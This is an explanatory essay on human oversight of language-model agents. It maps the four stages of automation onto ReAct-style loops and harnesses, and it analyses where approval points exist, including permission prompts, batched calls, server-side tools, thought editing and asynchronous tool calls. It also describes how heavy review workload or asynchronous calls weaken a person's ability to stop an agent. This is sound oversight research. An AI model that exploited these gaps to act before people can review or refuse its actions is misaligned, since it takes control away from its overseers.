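# Do reasoning-and-acting loops in language-model agents merge the stages of automation?

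## The four stages of automation and the agent loop

Human-factors engineering studies how people and machines work together. One of its oldest questions is what happens to people when a machine takes over part of their work. A pilot using autopilot still has to notice when it goes wrong, and how well the pilot can do that depends a good deal on which part of the job the machine took over. Engineers therefore divide the job into stages, often using a division that has been common since 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it.

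Language-model agents fit this scheme awkwardly. A language model is a program that continues text, and an agent is a language model connected to tools, so its text can trigger actions such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a payment. Many current agents descend from ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), a 2022 design in which one model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream, reads the results and continues. One process therefore appears to carry out all four stages. This raises a practical concern about supervision, because if the stages have merged, there may be no point between them where a person could step in.

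### The model of 2000

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. Its four stages are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. They follow a simple account of how people process information, in which a person senses it, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out.

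The collision-avoidance system on an airliner goes through all four stages. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to get their range and altitude (acquisition). It projects their flight paths forward and estimates how soon each will be at its closest (analysis). If that is too soon, it picks a manoeuvre and announces it in the cockpit, for example "climb" (decision). On most aircraft the pilot then flies the manoeuvre (implementation), though on some newer Airbus types the autopilot can fly it.

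Those two kinds of aircraft differ only at the fourth stage. The model allows for this by giving each stage its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a single system can have different levels at different stages. For decisions, the model uses a ten-level scale based on work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the machine ignores the person. Levels 5 to 7 matter for agents. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and acts if they don't. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

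The choice of stage and level matters because it affects the human operator. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of this research, concluded that people will be furthest "out of the loop" when AI completes an entire function, from gathering data to acting. They lose track of the situation and suffer most when the AI is wrong. A ReAct-style agent that runs without supervision automates an entire function in this way.

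The hardest line to draw is between analysis and decision, since both can happen inside a head or a processor without any visible sign. Parasuraman and his co-authors distinguished them by noting that a decision, unlike an inference, rests on explicit or implicit assumptions about the costs and values of the possible outcomes. "These two aircraft will pass within half a mile of each other" is analysis, because it is true or false whatever anybody wants. "Climb" is a decision, because choosing it means weighing a collision against minor disruption in the cabin, a little fuel and the chance of meeting a third aircraft higher up. NASA slides presenting the model simplify the four stages to two and divide them at this same line, with "what's going on" on one side and "what do we do?" on the other.

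The three authors called their four-stage scheme a simplification. In most tasks, they wrote, the stages depend on one another and overlap in time, and one could also see them as coordinated cycles of perception and action instead of a straight line from stimulus to response. They were trying to provide a structure that would be useful in practice, not to settle the structure of the human mind. Showing that an agent's stages overlap or repeat in cycles therefore doesn't refute the model, because the authors had already accepted as much about people. A system in which the division no longer helped a designer decide anything would be a more serious problem for the model.

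Researchers disagree about whether the model has helped designers so far. In 2017 the human-factors researcher David Kaber raised doubts about levels of automation as a design tool, and several colleagues replied. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the concept he had helped to create and argued that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were much more critical. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in a leading meta-analysis had used anyone but students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to those four and found that the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was zero in three of the five, strongly negative in one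 and perfectly positive in one. They also cited a US aviation report on airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on and off separately, in combinations that no single scale describes.

That is a serious criticism of the levels as a way to predict how well people will perform. It is less serious for the stages as a way to classify what a system does, which is the use that matters for agents, and people who work on AI still use them this way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of generative models in software security, adapts the decision and action stages to separate what a model may do alone from what a person must approve.

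Other critics would not start from a division of labour. As the National Academies summarise it, they object that such taxonomies fix who does what and treat people and machines as substitutes. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich design around interdependence instead. They lay out alternative ways of sharing the work and examine how people and machines could support one another in each. Defenders of levels, including Kaber and Mica Endsley, answer that levels can change from moment to moment and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. The interdependence view is persuasive for agents, since a person who approves an agent's command usually depends on the agent for most of what they know about it. But that person also needs a chance to refuse, and the stages are a reasonable guide to where that chance might come.

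### What the model does and what the harness does

An agent is two pieces of software working together. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, mostly for programming, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

The model reads text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its context is everything it reads when it produces the next token: the instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output, and any tool results. Some of its output is thought, which is text it writes to itself and which changes only its context. Some is a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains that both are sequences of tokens, and that the surrounding application uses the structure of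 the sequence to recognise a tool call and read it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own"; the application decides whether to execute the call.

The harness is the rest of the agent, and it is ordinary software. It assembles the context, sends it to the model, checks the reply for tool calls, runs them, and adds each result, called an observation, to the context for the next round. It also holds the rules for which calls run immediately, which need a person's permission, and which are forbidden.

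*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, describes one such loop in detail. In its example, a user asks the coding agent Codex for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model replies with reasoning about the diagram, followed by a call to the tool named "shell" with the command "cat README.md", which prints the file. The file stays unopened until the harness runs this command. The harness then adds the printed text to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model, which can take the contents into account and ask for something else. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user and no tool call.

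According to Bolin, one request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. Codex also includes everything the model needs in each request, so the server doesn't have to store the previous one. As a result, the model does no work on the task while a command is running or waiting to run. Whether the harness held the command for a second or a weekend, the model would afterwards read the same text, unless someone had added the time to it.

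The gap is easiest to see in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues studied, which has about 100 lines of code. Each step of its loop runs two consecutive instructions, one to query the model and one to execute the actions in its reply. A programmer who wanted a person to approve every action could add that check between the two. Nine of the eleven systems use some version of this cycle, though the larger ones complicate it. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, collects all the tool calls in one reply and executes them as a batch, in parallel if the settings allow. The model therefore receives no results until it has chosen every call in the batch. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a loop for robots that allows exactly one tool call per turn, because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict.

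As an exception to this division of labour, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers for some tools, such as web search and a sandbox for running code. The model searches, reads the results and searches again, and usually all these calls finish before the developer's application sees any of them. A gap between request and execution still exists on the server, but neither the developer nor the user is in a position to intervene. However, if the model requests one of these tools and one of the developer's own in the same group of calls, control returns to the developer first.

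### Where the stages fall in the loop

Action implementation is the easiest of the four stages to place. It happens outside the model, in the harness or another program that the harness calls. A finished tool call is a decision that has not yet been carried out, and it corresponds to the spoken instruction to "climb" in the collision-avoidance example.

Acquisition is split between the model and the harness. The model's output specifies which file to read, such as README.md, and the harness fetches the text. The terminology is confusing because "cat README.md" is an action in research on agents but information acquisition in human factors. The same step of the loop ends one sequence (decide to look, then look) and starts the next. Harnesses do tend to distinguish tools that only look from tools that make changes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run several calls in parallel if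 they only read or search, and by default runs calls that edit files or execute commands one at a time.

The model's output contains both analysis and decision, and the test about costs and values helps somewhat to separate them. If an agent writes that the tests fail because a settings file is out of date, that is analysis. If it then writes that it will delete the file and generate a new one, it has decided, and its decision assumes that the contents of the old file are worth less than a working test. That assumption may enter earlier and less visibly. "This file looks unused" is phrased as an observation, but it may already largely settle the decision to delete. No special token marks the change from analysis to decision. The test about costs and values does show that a tool call reflects a decision, because issuing one call out of all the possible ones means preferring its likely outcome,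 whether or not any earlier thought said so. A decision therefore exists by the time the tool call is complete, but it is harder to tell how long before that it was made.

### Three meanings of "the stages collapse"

The claim that agents merge the stages of automation can mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The claim that the loop merges the stages may mean that a single mechanism performs all four. This is true of the model's share of the work, since a single network produces the thoughts and the tool calls by a single procedure, but not of the whole agent, because the harness carries out the actions. Even if one mechanism did perform every stage, that would not rule out human intervention. When a bank clerk reads a customer's letter, checks the account, decides that the transfer is in order and types it into the system, one brain does all of this,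 and no one could say exactly when checking turned into deciding. Someone can still stop a large transfer because the bank's procedure holds it until a second clerk releases it. Conversely, separate mechanisms don't guarantee a chance to intervene. In a car's airbag, separate parts sense the crash, assess it, trigger the charge and inflate the bag, but the whole sequence takes a few hundredths of a second, which is too fast for a person to intervene.

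The claim that the stages merge may also mean that they alternate too fast or too irregularly to be listed in order. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) models an agent's operation as a loop of eight stages, including retrieval, reasoning, action selection, execution and observation, but adds that simple agents skip some of them and that an agent may repeat the last three many times within one plan. The stages therefore follow no fixed sequence, but the record of a run still shows which call came after which result, and the 2000 model never required each stage to occur once and in turn. Speed is a harder problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who face a mass of intermediate actions and outputs "generated faster than they can meaningfully review them". However, an airbag must act at once, whereas a harness can pause the agent, so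 an agent acts too fast for its supervisor only if somebody has chosen to let it.

The last meaning is the one that matters for safety, because a person would have no point at which to step in between the stages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes close to saying this. It argues that existing models of oversight suit a classifier whose output a person receives, but that approving each action is "impossible by construction" once the system is an agent that plans, acts and remembers across a long task.

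The claim that the loop merges the stages is mistaken as a description of how agents are built. Approval is possible because the model can only output a request for an action, which the harness must then carry out. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations that people built on the platform n8n, shows that much depends on how the model is connected to external actions. The model's output may trigger an action directly, pass through a logical condition first, or be only an email draft that a person then sends. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats approval of each action as one workable level among several, distinct from the next level up, at which a person sets limits in advance and supervises. Its central claim is that the right level differs from action to action. The claim that the stages merge makes better sense as a remark about workload. A person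 who has to approve several hundred calls in an afternoon will not judge each of them properly, so the approval step may exist in the software but be useless to that person.

### What an intervention point requires

"Intervention point" therefore needs a stricter meaning than "a gap in the code", and from here on it means a place in an agent's run that meets four conditions. These are working criteria made for judging agents, and other people might define them slightly differently.

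The person has to be able to see an action before it happens. Tool calls meet this requirement well, and thoughts less well. In the Codex example, the user can read the command and the folder it will run in as plain text, while the reasoning before the command appears as a summary and an encrypted block that the user cannot read.

The action also has to be fully specified, so that the person sees what will run. If a command to delete the folder "project/build" is cut off before "build", it becomes a command to delete the whole project. When the model's reply hits its length limit, Pi, a small open-source agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, does not run any of the tool calls in it, because a truncated call can pass the format check and still lack part of its input.

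The harness must hold the action until someone approves it. Level 5 of the old scale works this way, as do the permission prompts that coding agents show before running a command. Level 6 holds the action only for a limited time, so a person who doesn't respond before then has in effect agreed. Level 7 doesn't wait for approval, and neither, from the developer's side, do most of the calls that run on a provider's own servers.

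Finally, the person needs enough time and information to judge. A glance is enough to approve "cat README.md", but approving a change to a database requires knowing which database it is, what depends on it and whether a backup exists. Little of that may appear in the command. Mitchell and colleagues write that a conscientious approver has to keep in mind the agent's goals, its plan over many steps, its current state and what it has already done, and that present interfaces are not designed to support such a load. A programmer can verify the first three conditions by reading the harness's code, but this fourth condition is a matter of degree and depends on the task and the person approving.

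This yardstick most closely resembles a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which sets four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and intentions that fit the role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes causal power as the ability to influence the system in ways that matter to one's goals, and epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the situation, the possible interventions and their consequences. An action that waits for release gives a person causal power over it, and the yardstick's other three conditions together amount to epistemic access. The yardstick leaves out self-control and good intentions because they belong to the overseer and don't depend on where in the loop the overseer is, so a reviewer who clicks "yes" without reading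 still had an intervention point but didn't use it.

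## ReAct, 2022: one model writes both thoughts and actions

Before ReAct, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it can't look anything up, so one wrong fact early on can make the later steps wrong too. Other systems had a model pick actions in a text game or a web browser with little or no written reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had one model write both its reasoning and its actions in a single stretch of text. The paper is useful for finding lines between the stages of automation because it defines a thought formally and prints complete records of what the model wrote.

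### A thought is one more action

The formal setup is a common one for agents. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ from a set A of available actions. A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each action in the context cₜ, which is the whole history up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

For the agent that answers questions from Wikipedia, the action space A contains three actions. The agent can search for an article by name and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence in that article containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

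ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text. An action âₜ from L is called a thought. It has no effect on the environment, so no observation comes back, and the thought is simply added to the end of the context, giving cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). It can still be useful because the policy takes it into account at the next step. Choosing the right action from a long history may take a lot of reasoning, and thoughts let the model do some of it in writing.

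In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, ReAct's thoughts are literally commands. The player types commands such as "go to fridge 1", and the game returns a description of what happened. To express a thought, the model writes "think:" followed by a sentence. The game returns "OK.", which is technically an observation but contains no information about the household, and nothing in the game changes.

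With the enlarged set, the model writes its analysis, decisions and commands to act in one output stream. Statements of fact, preferences and plans all belong to L, and the formalism does not distinguish among them. It distinguishes only between L, the text that stays in the context, and A, the text that goes to the environment. Implementation happens in the environment, which is the Wikipedia interface or the game.

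A language model can write something that looks like an observation, since observations are also text. When Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on 3,000 successful records, the training text included observations along with thoughts and actions. An observation is trustworthy only because the surrounding program stops the model after each action and inserts the real result. Little could go wrong in these experiments, because the agent could not edit Wikipedia and its shopping site was simulated. Yao and colleagues warn that connecting a model to a wider set of actions could be dangerous.

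### One trace, line by line

Fever is a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. For each claim, a system has to answer that the evidence supports it, refutes it, or is insufficient. One record in the paper's appendix shows PaLM-540B, a large language model from Google, checking the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space programme. The table shortens each line of the record and assigns it to a stage.

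| Line | Content | Source of the text | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | Search for Soyuz and find out whether it was part of the programme | Model | Decision |
| Action 1 | Search[Soyuz] | Model | Command to acquire information |
| Observation 1 | The start of an article, on the word "Soyuz" | Wikipedia interface | Acquisition |
| Thought 2 | The text doesn't mention the American programme, so search for that programme | Model | Analysis, then decision |
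| Action 2 | Search[American space program] | Model | Command to acquire information |
| Observation 2 | The start of an article on space policy | Wikipedia interface | Acquisition |
| Thought 3 | The text doesn't mention Soyuz, so it is unclear whether the claim is true | Model | Analysis |
| Action 3 | Finish[NOT ENOUGH INFO] | Model | Decision, and command to deliver the answer |
| Observation 3 | Episode finished | Surrounding program | Implementation complete |

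The answer was wrong. Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft, and the correct label was "refutes".

The observations are easy to assign to a stage because the model didn't write them. The searches are fairly easy too, since every action available to this agent except "finish" only fetches text, as "cat README.md" did for Codex. In ALFWorld, "open fridge 1" is harder to assign because it both changes the simulated world, by opening the fridge, and acquires information, by revealing what is inside. Nobody could approve one without approving the other.

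Thought 2 contains two stages in one sentence. The first half, that the article doesn't mention the American programme, is analysis. The second half is a decision, because the agent picks one search over others it could have made. A reader can divide the sentence at the word "so", but that division is only grammatical. The model generated the whole sentence without interruption, and no program acted between the two halves.

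Some sentences can't be divided between stages even there. The shopping prompt includes a human-written example thought that a deodorant comes in the right scent and size and "seems good to buy". That last phrase both describes the product and nearly settles the purchase.

Thought 3 has the opposite problem because it contains no decision. Being unsure whether a claim is true doesn't determine what to do about it. The agent could have guessed, or searched for the Soviet space programme, which would probably have given it the answer. Stopping with "not enough information" makes sense only if a wrong answer would be worse than no answer, or if another search isn't worth the trouble. The record shows no such comparison, and the decision first appears in the action itself.

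The prompt for Fever likely explains this result. It contained three worked examples, and in one of them a person had written "I am not sure if this claim is true or not" and then finished with "not enough information". The model's third thought ends in exactly those words, and the same action follows. The model may have been copying a pattern, without anything resembling a weighing of costs. This possibility is the main objection to ReAct, discussed below.

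### How often the model writes a thought

For question answering, Yao and colleagues used strict alternation of thought, action and observation. Every example in the prompt followed that format, and the model kept to it. In ALFWorld, a game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps, and a thought before every step would add little. The ALFWorld examples therefore used sparse thoughts, written only at useful moments, such as when a subgoal was complete, and the model chose when to write one.

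In one published game, the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The model begins by writing two thoughts. In the first, it breaks the task down into finding a knife, cleaning it in the sink and putting it down. In the second, it lists the places where a knife might be and proposes to check them one by one, starting with cabinet 1. It then makes eleven moves in a row without writing a thought, going through six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops in the order listed. It writes another thought when it finds the knife, another after picking it up, and a last one after washing it. The game takes sixteen actions and five thoughts in total.

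One early decision therefore covered eleven actions. This makes the decision stage easier to find in some ways, since the plan can be read before the first move. But a person reading only the thoughts would see nothing new for eleven moves, and would miss that the agent passed six closed cabinets and drawers without opening them. It succeeded because the knife was lying on a countertop. If thoughts and actions had strictly alternated, the model would have had to write something at each closed cabinet or drawer, though what it wrote might not have been sensible.

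The two formats differ only in how much explanation accompanies the actions. In both, the model issues each action as a separate command, so a program that held commands for approval would work equally well with either.

### What the tests found

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with acting-only and reasoning-only prompts. They wrote a few worked examples by hand for each task, then deleted the thoughts to make the acting-only prompt, or the actions and observations to make the reasoning-only prompt. The main comparison used PaLM-540B without further training. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. In WebShop, the simulated shopping site, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

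| Test | ReAct | Acting only | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact answers | 27.4% | 25.7% | 29.4% |
| Fever, accuracy | 60.9% | 58.9% | 56.3% |
| ALFWorld, best of six prompts | 71% | 45% | – |
| WebShop, success rate | 40.0% | 30.1% | – |

The question-answering results were modest even in 2022, and the scores are now of historical interest. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than both reasoning without lookups and a prompt that asked directly for the answer (28.7%). It did best when combined with reasoning alone. In one arrangement, ReAct went first, and if it had no answer after seven steps, the system took a majority vote among 21 separate chains of thought. This scored 35.1% on HotpotQA. The reverse arrangement, which started with the vote and used ReAct when no answer had a majority, scored 64.6% on Fever. In both cases the switch depended on a simple count of steps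 or votes, so the system could interrupt the loop without information about which stage the model was in.

The ALFWorld result is much larger, and it gave the most support to the claim that thoughts help an agent act. Across 134 games, the best of six prompts with thoughts scored 71%, and the average was 57%. Even the worst, at 48%, beat the best prompt without thoughts. The comparison may not have fully excluded thoughts from the acting-only prompts, because the paper's printed example of one contains a thought, although it is captioned as having none.

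Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA records by hand, half from ReAct and half from reasoning only, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures in reasoning only and none in ReAct. Faulty reasoning, which included repeating earlier thoughts and actions in a loop, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning only. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful. They argue that interleaving keeps the model close to the facts but makes its reasoning less flexible.

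The thoughts also made it possible to spot correct answers reached for bad reasons, which were about 6% of ReAct's correct answers and 14% of those from reasoning only. One question asked which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. ReAct found an article about a district of Venice, found nothing for the second name, wrote that *About Time* is a film from 2013, and concluded that San Marco came first. This counted as correct, but anyone who read the thoughts would have rejected it.

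A further test in ALFWorld restricted the agent's thoughts to resemble those in Inner Monologue, an earlier robot-planning system that fed descriptions of the scene and the task back to a language model. The agent could use thoughts only to break down the goal and restate the current subgoal. It could not use them to note that a subgoal was finished, work out what came next, or suggest where an object was likely to be. The best result fell from 71% to 53%. In the clean-knife game, the restricted agent wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", picked up the unwashed one, put it on the countertop and kept trying to put it there again.

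In terms of the four stages, the variant had lost much of its written analysis and decision-making, and it did worse, which suggests that the content of thoughts matters. However, the examples for this variant also repeated a thought before nearly every action, so the number of thoughts changed along with their content, and the test can't fully separate the two effects.

### Correcting the agent by editing its thoughts

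The paper also proposes a way for people to intervene. Because the policy takes earlier thoughts as input, a person could change what the agent does next by replacing a thought âₜ in the context and letting the model continue.

*ReAct*, a Google blog post about the work (Yao and Cao, 2022), describes the published demonstration, a single ALFWorld game in which the agent has to retrieve a keychain. Without human help, the agent failed because a thought, its 17th output, contained a false sentence. When a person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the 23rd output, the agent completed the task.

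Yao and colleagues argue that editing the agent's thoughts is far less work than acting in its place, which would have meant typing tens of actions. They also think an edited thought can change the agent's beliefs about the situation or its style of reasoning, whereas correcting a few actions may leave the cause of the mistake in place, and a person can't adjust a model's parameters mid-task. They call this an exciting direction for human alignment and leave systematic study to future work.

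If it works, thought editing would let a person intervene between analysis and decision, the two stages that are hardest to separate. In ALFWorld, the program sends each thought to the game as a command and gets "OK." back. A programmer could pause the program at that point and let a person read and change the thought before the model chose another action. However, thought editing relies on the agent's actions following from its thoughts, and one successful game is weak evidence that they do.

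### Whether the thoughts do the work

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested that assumption in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They kept ALFWorld and the original ReAct prompt format, two worked examples followed by a new task, and changed only the examples. They ran all 134 games on two versions of GPT-3.5 but, to save money, only 60 each on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

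Some of their changes moved the thoughts, collecting them into one long thought at the start instead of spreading them among the actions. This thought left out specific object numbers, since the agent can't know those in advance. Other changes altered the content. In a placebo version, every thought was a generic encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another version inserted two commands that fail, and its printed prompt contains no thoughts. The last group of changes made the examples less like the new task, by replacing objects and places with synonyms or by taking both examples from a different type of task.

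| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ReAct) | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Failed commands inserted | 43.3% | 47% | 50% | 53.3% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

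For the three GPT models, moving the thoughts to the start improved the results considerably, and placebo thoughts did little harm or even helped. Examples from a different type of task ruined the results for every model. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's success. They attribute most of the apparent reasoning to the model retrieving a pattern from examples that closely resemble the task.

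The first part of the conclusion holds up reasonably well for the GPT models but less well for Claude 3 Opus, which did best with the original prompt. With placebo thoughts, it won 18 of its 60 games, down from 34. That drop is too large to attribute to chance and suggests that the content of the thoughts did matter for this model. The decline when the thoughts moved to the start was only four games and could easily be noise.

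The evidence on similarity is also flawed. A search-and-replace appears to have changed parts of other words in the printed synonym prompt. The replacement for "pen" also changed "open", so the agent in the example tries to "oballpointpen" the refrigerator, and "potatoes" became something close to "saucepanatoes". An agent that copied this example would type a command that the game doesn't recognise, so the collapse of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.6% is weak evidence about the effect of synonyms.

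The test with examples from another type of task has a different weakness. The GPT models were shown only the commands that appeared in their examples. A model that had to heat something saw two examples of putting things down, so it might have failed because it had never seen the command for heating, even if it could reason well. A smaller experiment avoids this problem. GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two objects, which takes no new commands. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. This is better evidence that the model relied on the examples, which the borrowed sentence in the Soyuz trace also suggests.

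*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a later version of the work, adds the missing comparison with an acting-only prompt for the same models. A newer release of GPT-4 won 70% of its games without thoughts and 26.7% with them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better without them (34.3% against 27.6%). GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus did better with them, Claude by 56.6% to 43.3%. So the large advantage that Yao and colleagues found for thoughts in ALFWorld does not hold for models in general.

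The prompt format is a more likely cause of GPT-4's low score than a decline in household reasoning from earlier models. Yao and colleagues had also tried their prompts on a version of GPT-3, which won 78.4% of the games. Verma and colleagues report that all the Claude models scored zero with the original prompt. Adding an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else helped Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus but not the smaller Haiku, and it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to about 1%. Given such large changes, the scores may reflect how well each model handles an unfamiliar format as much as the value of thinking before acting.

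Bhambri and colleagues also extended the tests to newer models and to WebShop, but the results were mostly inconclusive. GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 model scored zero in ALFWorld under every prompt. In WebShop, no model scored above 8% with any prompt, compared with 40% in the original paper. When nearly every run fails, it is hard to tell which prompt is better. All of these models also learned the ReAct format from examples in the prompt, and none was trained to reason between tool calls, as many later models are.

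The most worrying finding for thought editing is a side result about how often models followed a thought with an invalid action, one the game could not carry out. This happened 40% of the time with GPT-3.5 Instruct, 80% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90% with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model. Even if a person had corrected those thoughts perfectly, the agent could still have attempted something impossible. Verma and colleagues did not test thought editing directly, because they changed the examples, whose altered thoughts the models then imitated, and did not edit thoughts during a run. But if a GPT model does about as well with empty thoughts as with sensible ones, there is little reason to expect that improving one of its thoughts will reliably improve its next action.

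How well an edit steers the agent probably depends a lot on whether it adds information or only corrects the agent's reasoning. The keychain example included hints, which gave the agent information it lacked. A hint works like a further instruction from the user, and the placebo results give no reason to think that models ignore those. An edit that only corrects reasoning relies much more on the model acting in line with text that appears to be its own. In either case, the person changes the context and the model samples a new action, which may not be the one the person had in mind.

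Thought editing is therefore not an intervention point in the strict sense. The person can see the thought and the program can wait, but the next action doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing definite to approve or refuse. After editing a thought, the person still has to check the next command. Refusing that command works even if the thoughts had no influence on it, because the command never reaches the environment. Editing also requires access to the thoughts, and for some current models developers may not alter them at all.

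## Models trained to call tools while they reason

ReAct used worked examples in the prompt to get models to alternate thoughts and actions, and its success often depended on how closely those examples matched the task. Developers have since turned to training models to run this loop. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, November 2026), a study of how models learn to use tools, describes the usual recipe as two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the format and mechanics of a call by imitating complete records of tool use. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts many problems itself, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely.

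OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, were early commercial examples. According to their system card (OpenAI, 2025), the models use tools inside their chains of thought, for instance to crop an image, search the web or run Python partway through an analysis. OpenAI trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning on those chains of thought.

Anthropic introduced the same behaviour as an option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think before it answered but not between tool calls, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page from AWS, which also sells access to Claude. The Claude 4 models added interleaved thinking, meaning reasoning between tool calls as well as before the first. Developers had to turn it on with a header, a setting sent with a request, whose name includes the date 14 May 2025. The header has no effect on recent models because they interleave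 automatically, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic also publishes fixed tool definitions for common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them.

The current flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI reason by default. Developers can't turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2, although the model may skip it for simple requests, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI also rejects requests to turn reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra, and its guide to reasoning models describes thinking between tool calls as a standard ability.

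### One request, block by block

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* follows a single request through the interface. A user asks what the total revenue would be from selling 150 units at $50 each and how that compares with average monthly revenue. The developer has given Claude a calculator and a database query tool.

| Block | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Work out 150 × $50 first | Model, first response |
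| Tool call | Calculator, with the input "150 * 50" | Model, first response |
| Tool result | 7500 | Developer's software |
| Thinking | The total is $7,500, so query the database to compare | Model, second response |
| Tool call | Database query for average revenue | Model, second response |
| Tool result | 5200 | Developer's software |
| Thinking | $7,500 is 44% more than $5,200 | Model, third response |
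| Text | The answer to the user | Model, third response |

Every block has a type label, so the developer's software can find tool calls without searching the model's prose. The response ends after each tool call, with "tool_use" as the stop reason. The model generates nothing more until the software sends a new request containing the result. OpenAI documents the same sequence for ordinary function calls.

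The tool-call label marks the end of a decision and the tool-result label marks the arrival of new information, but there is still no label between analysis and decision. The second thinking block contains both the observation about the total and the choice to query the database. The decision is also incomplete when that block ends, because the query first appears in the call. If the query averaged the wrong column, a reviewer would find the mistake in the call and might see nothing wrong in the thinking.

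Without interleaved thinking, the model would have planned both steps at the start and sent the database query without reasoning again after the calculator returned its result. The model can make the calls in sequence either way, but interleaving adds a written analysis of each result. This analysis makes little difference when the result is 7500 but could matter when the result is an error message or a suspicious number.

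Several recent Claude models can also write a progress update, a short note for the person watching, just before a tool call. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that a piece of code never refreshes an expired login token and that it is editing the file to fix this, then makes the call to edit the file. These updates are the closest current equivalent to the collision-avoidance system announcing "climb" in the cockpit, but they are less dependable. The model can omit any of them, and it writes fewer in long chains of calls, where a supervisor might need them most.

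The labels also depend on the model producing the right format. With thinking turned off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text. Software that looks for labelled calls would not detect it, so the task might stall, but no unlabelled action would run.

### When the developer's software doesn't stop the model

OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a setting, available from GPT-6 Astra onwards, that lets the model keep working after it calls a tool instead of waiting for the result. For example, the model can start a slow price lookup, answer another part of the question, and use the price when it arrives. The developer's application still runs the tool, so the application can hold the call for approval.

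However, a refusal has less effect if it comes late. An ordinary call pauses the model until the refusal arrives, but after an asynchronous call the model may already have reasoned further or called other tools on the assumption that the first call would go through. OpenAI suggests also using asynchronous calls to ask the user a question while the model continues with independent work, and advises developers to instruct the model to wait before any step that needs the answer. This protection works only if the model follows the instruction, whereas an ordinary call stops the model regardless.

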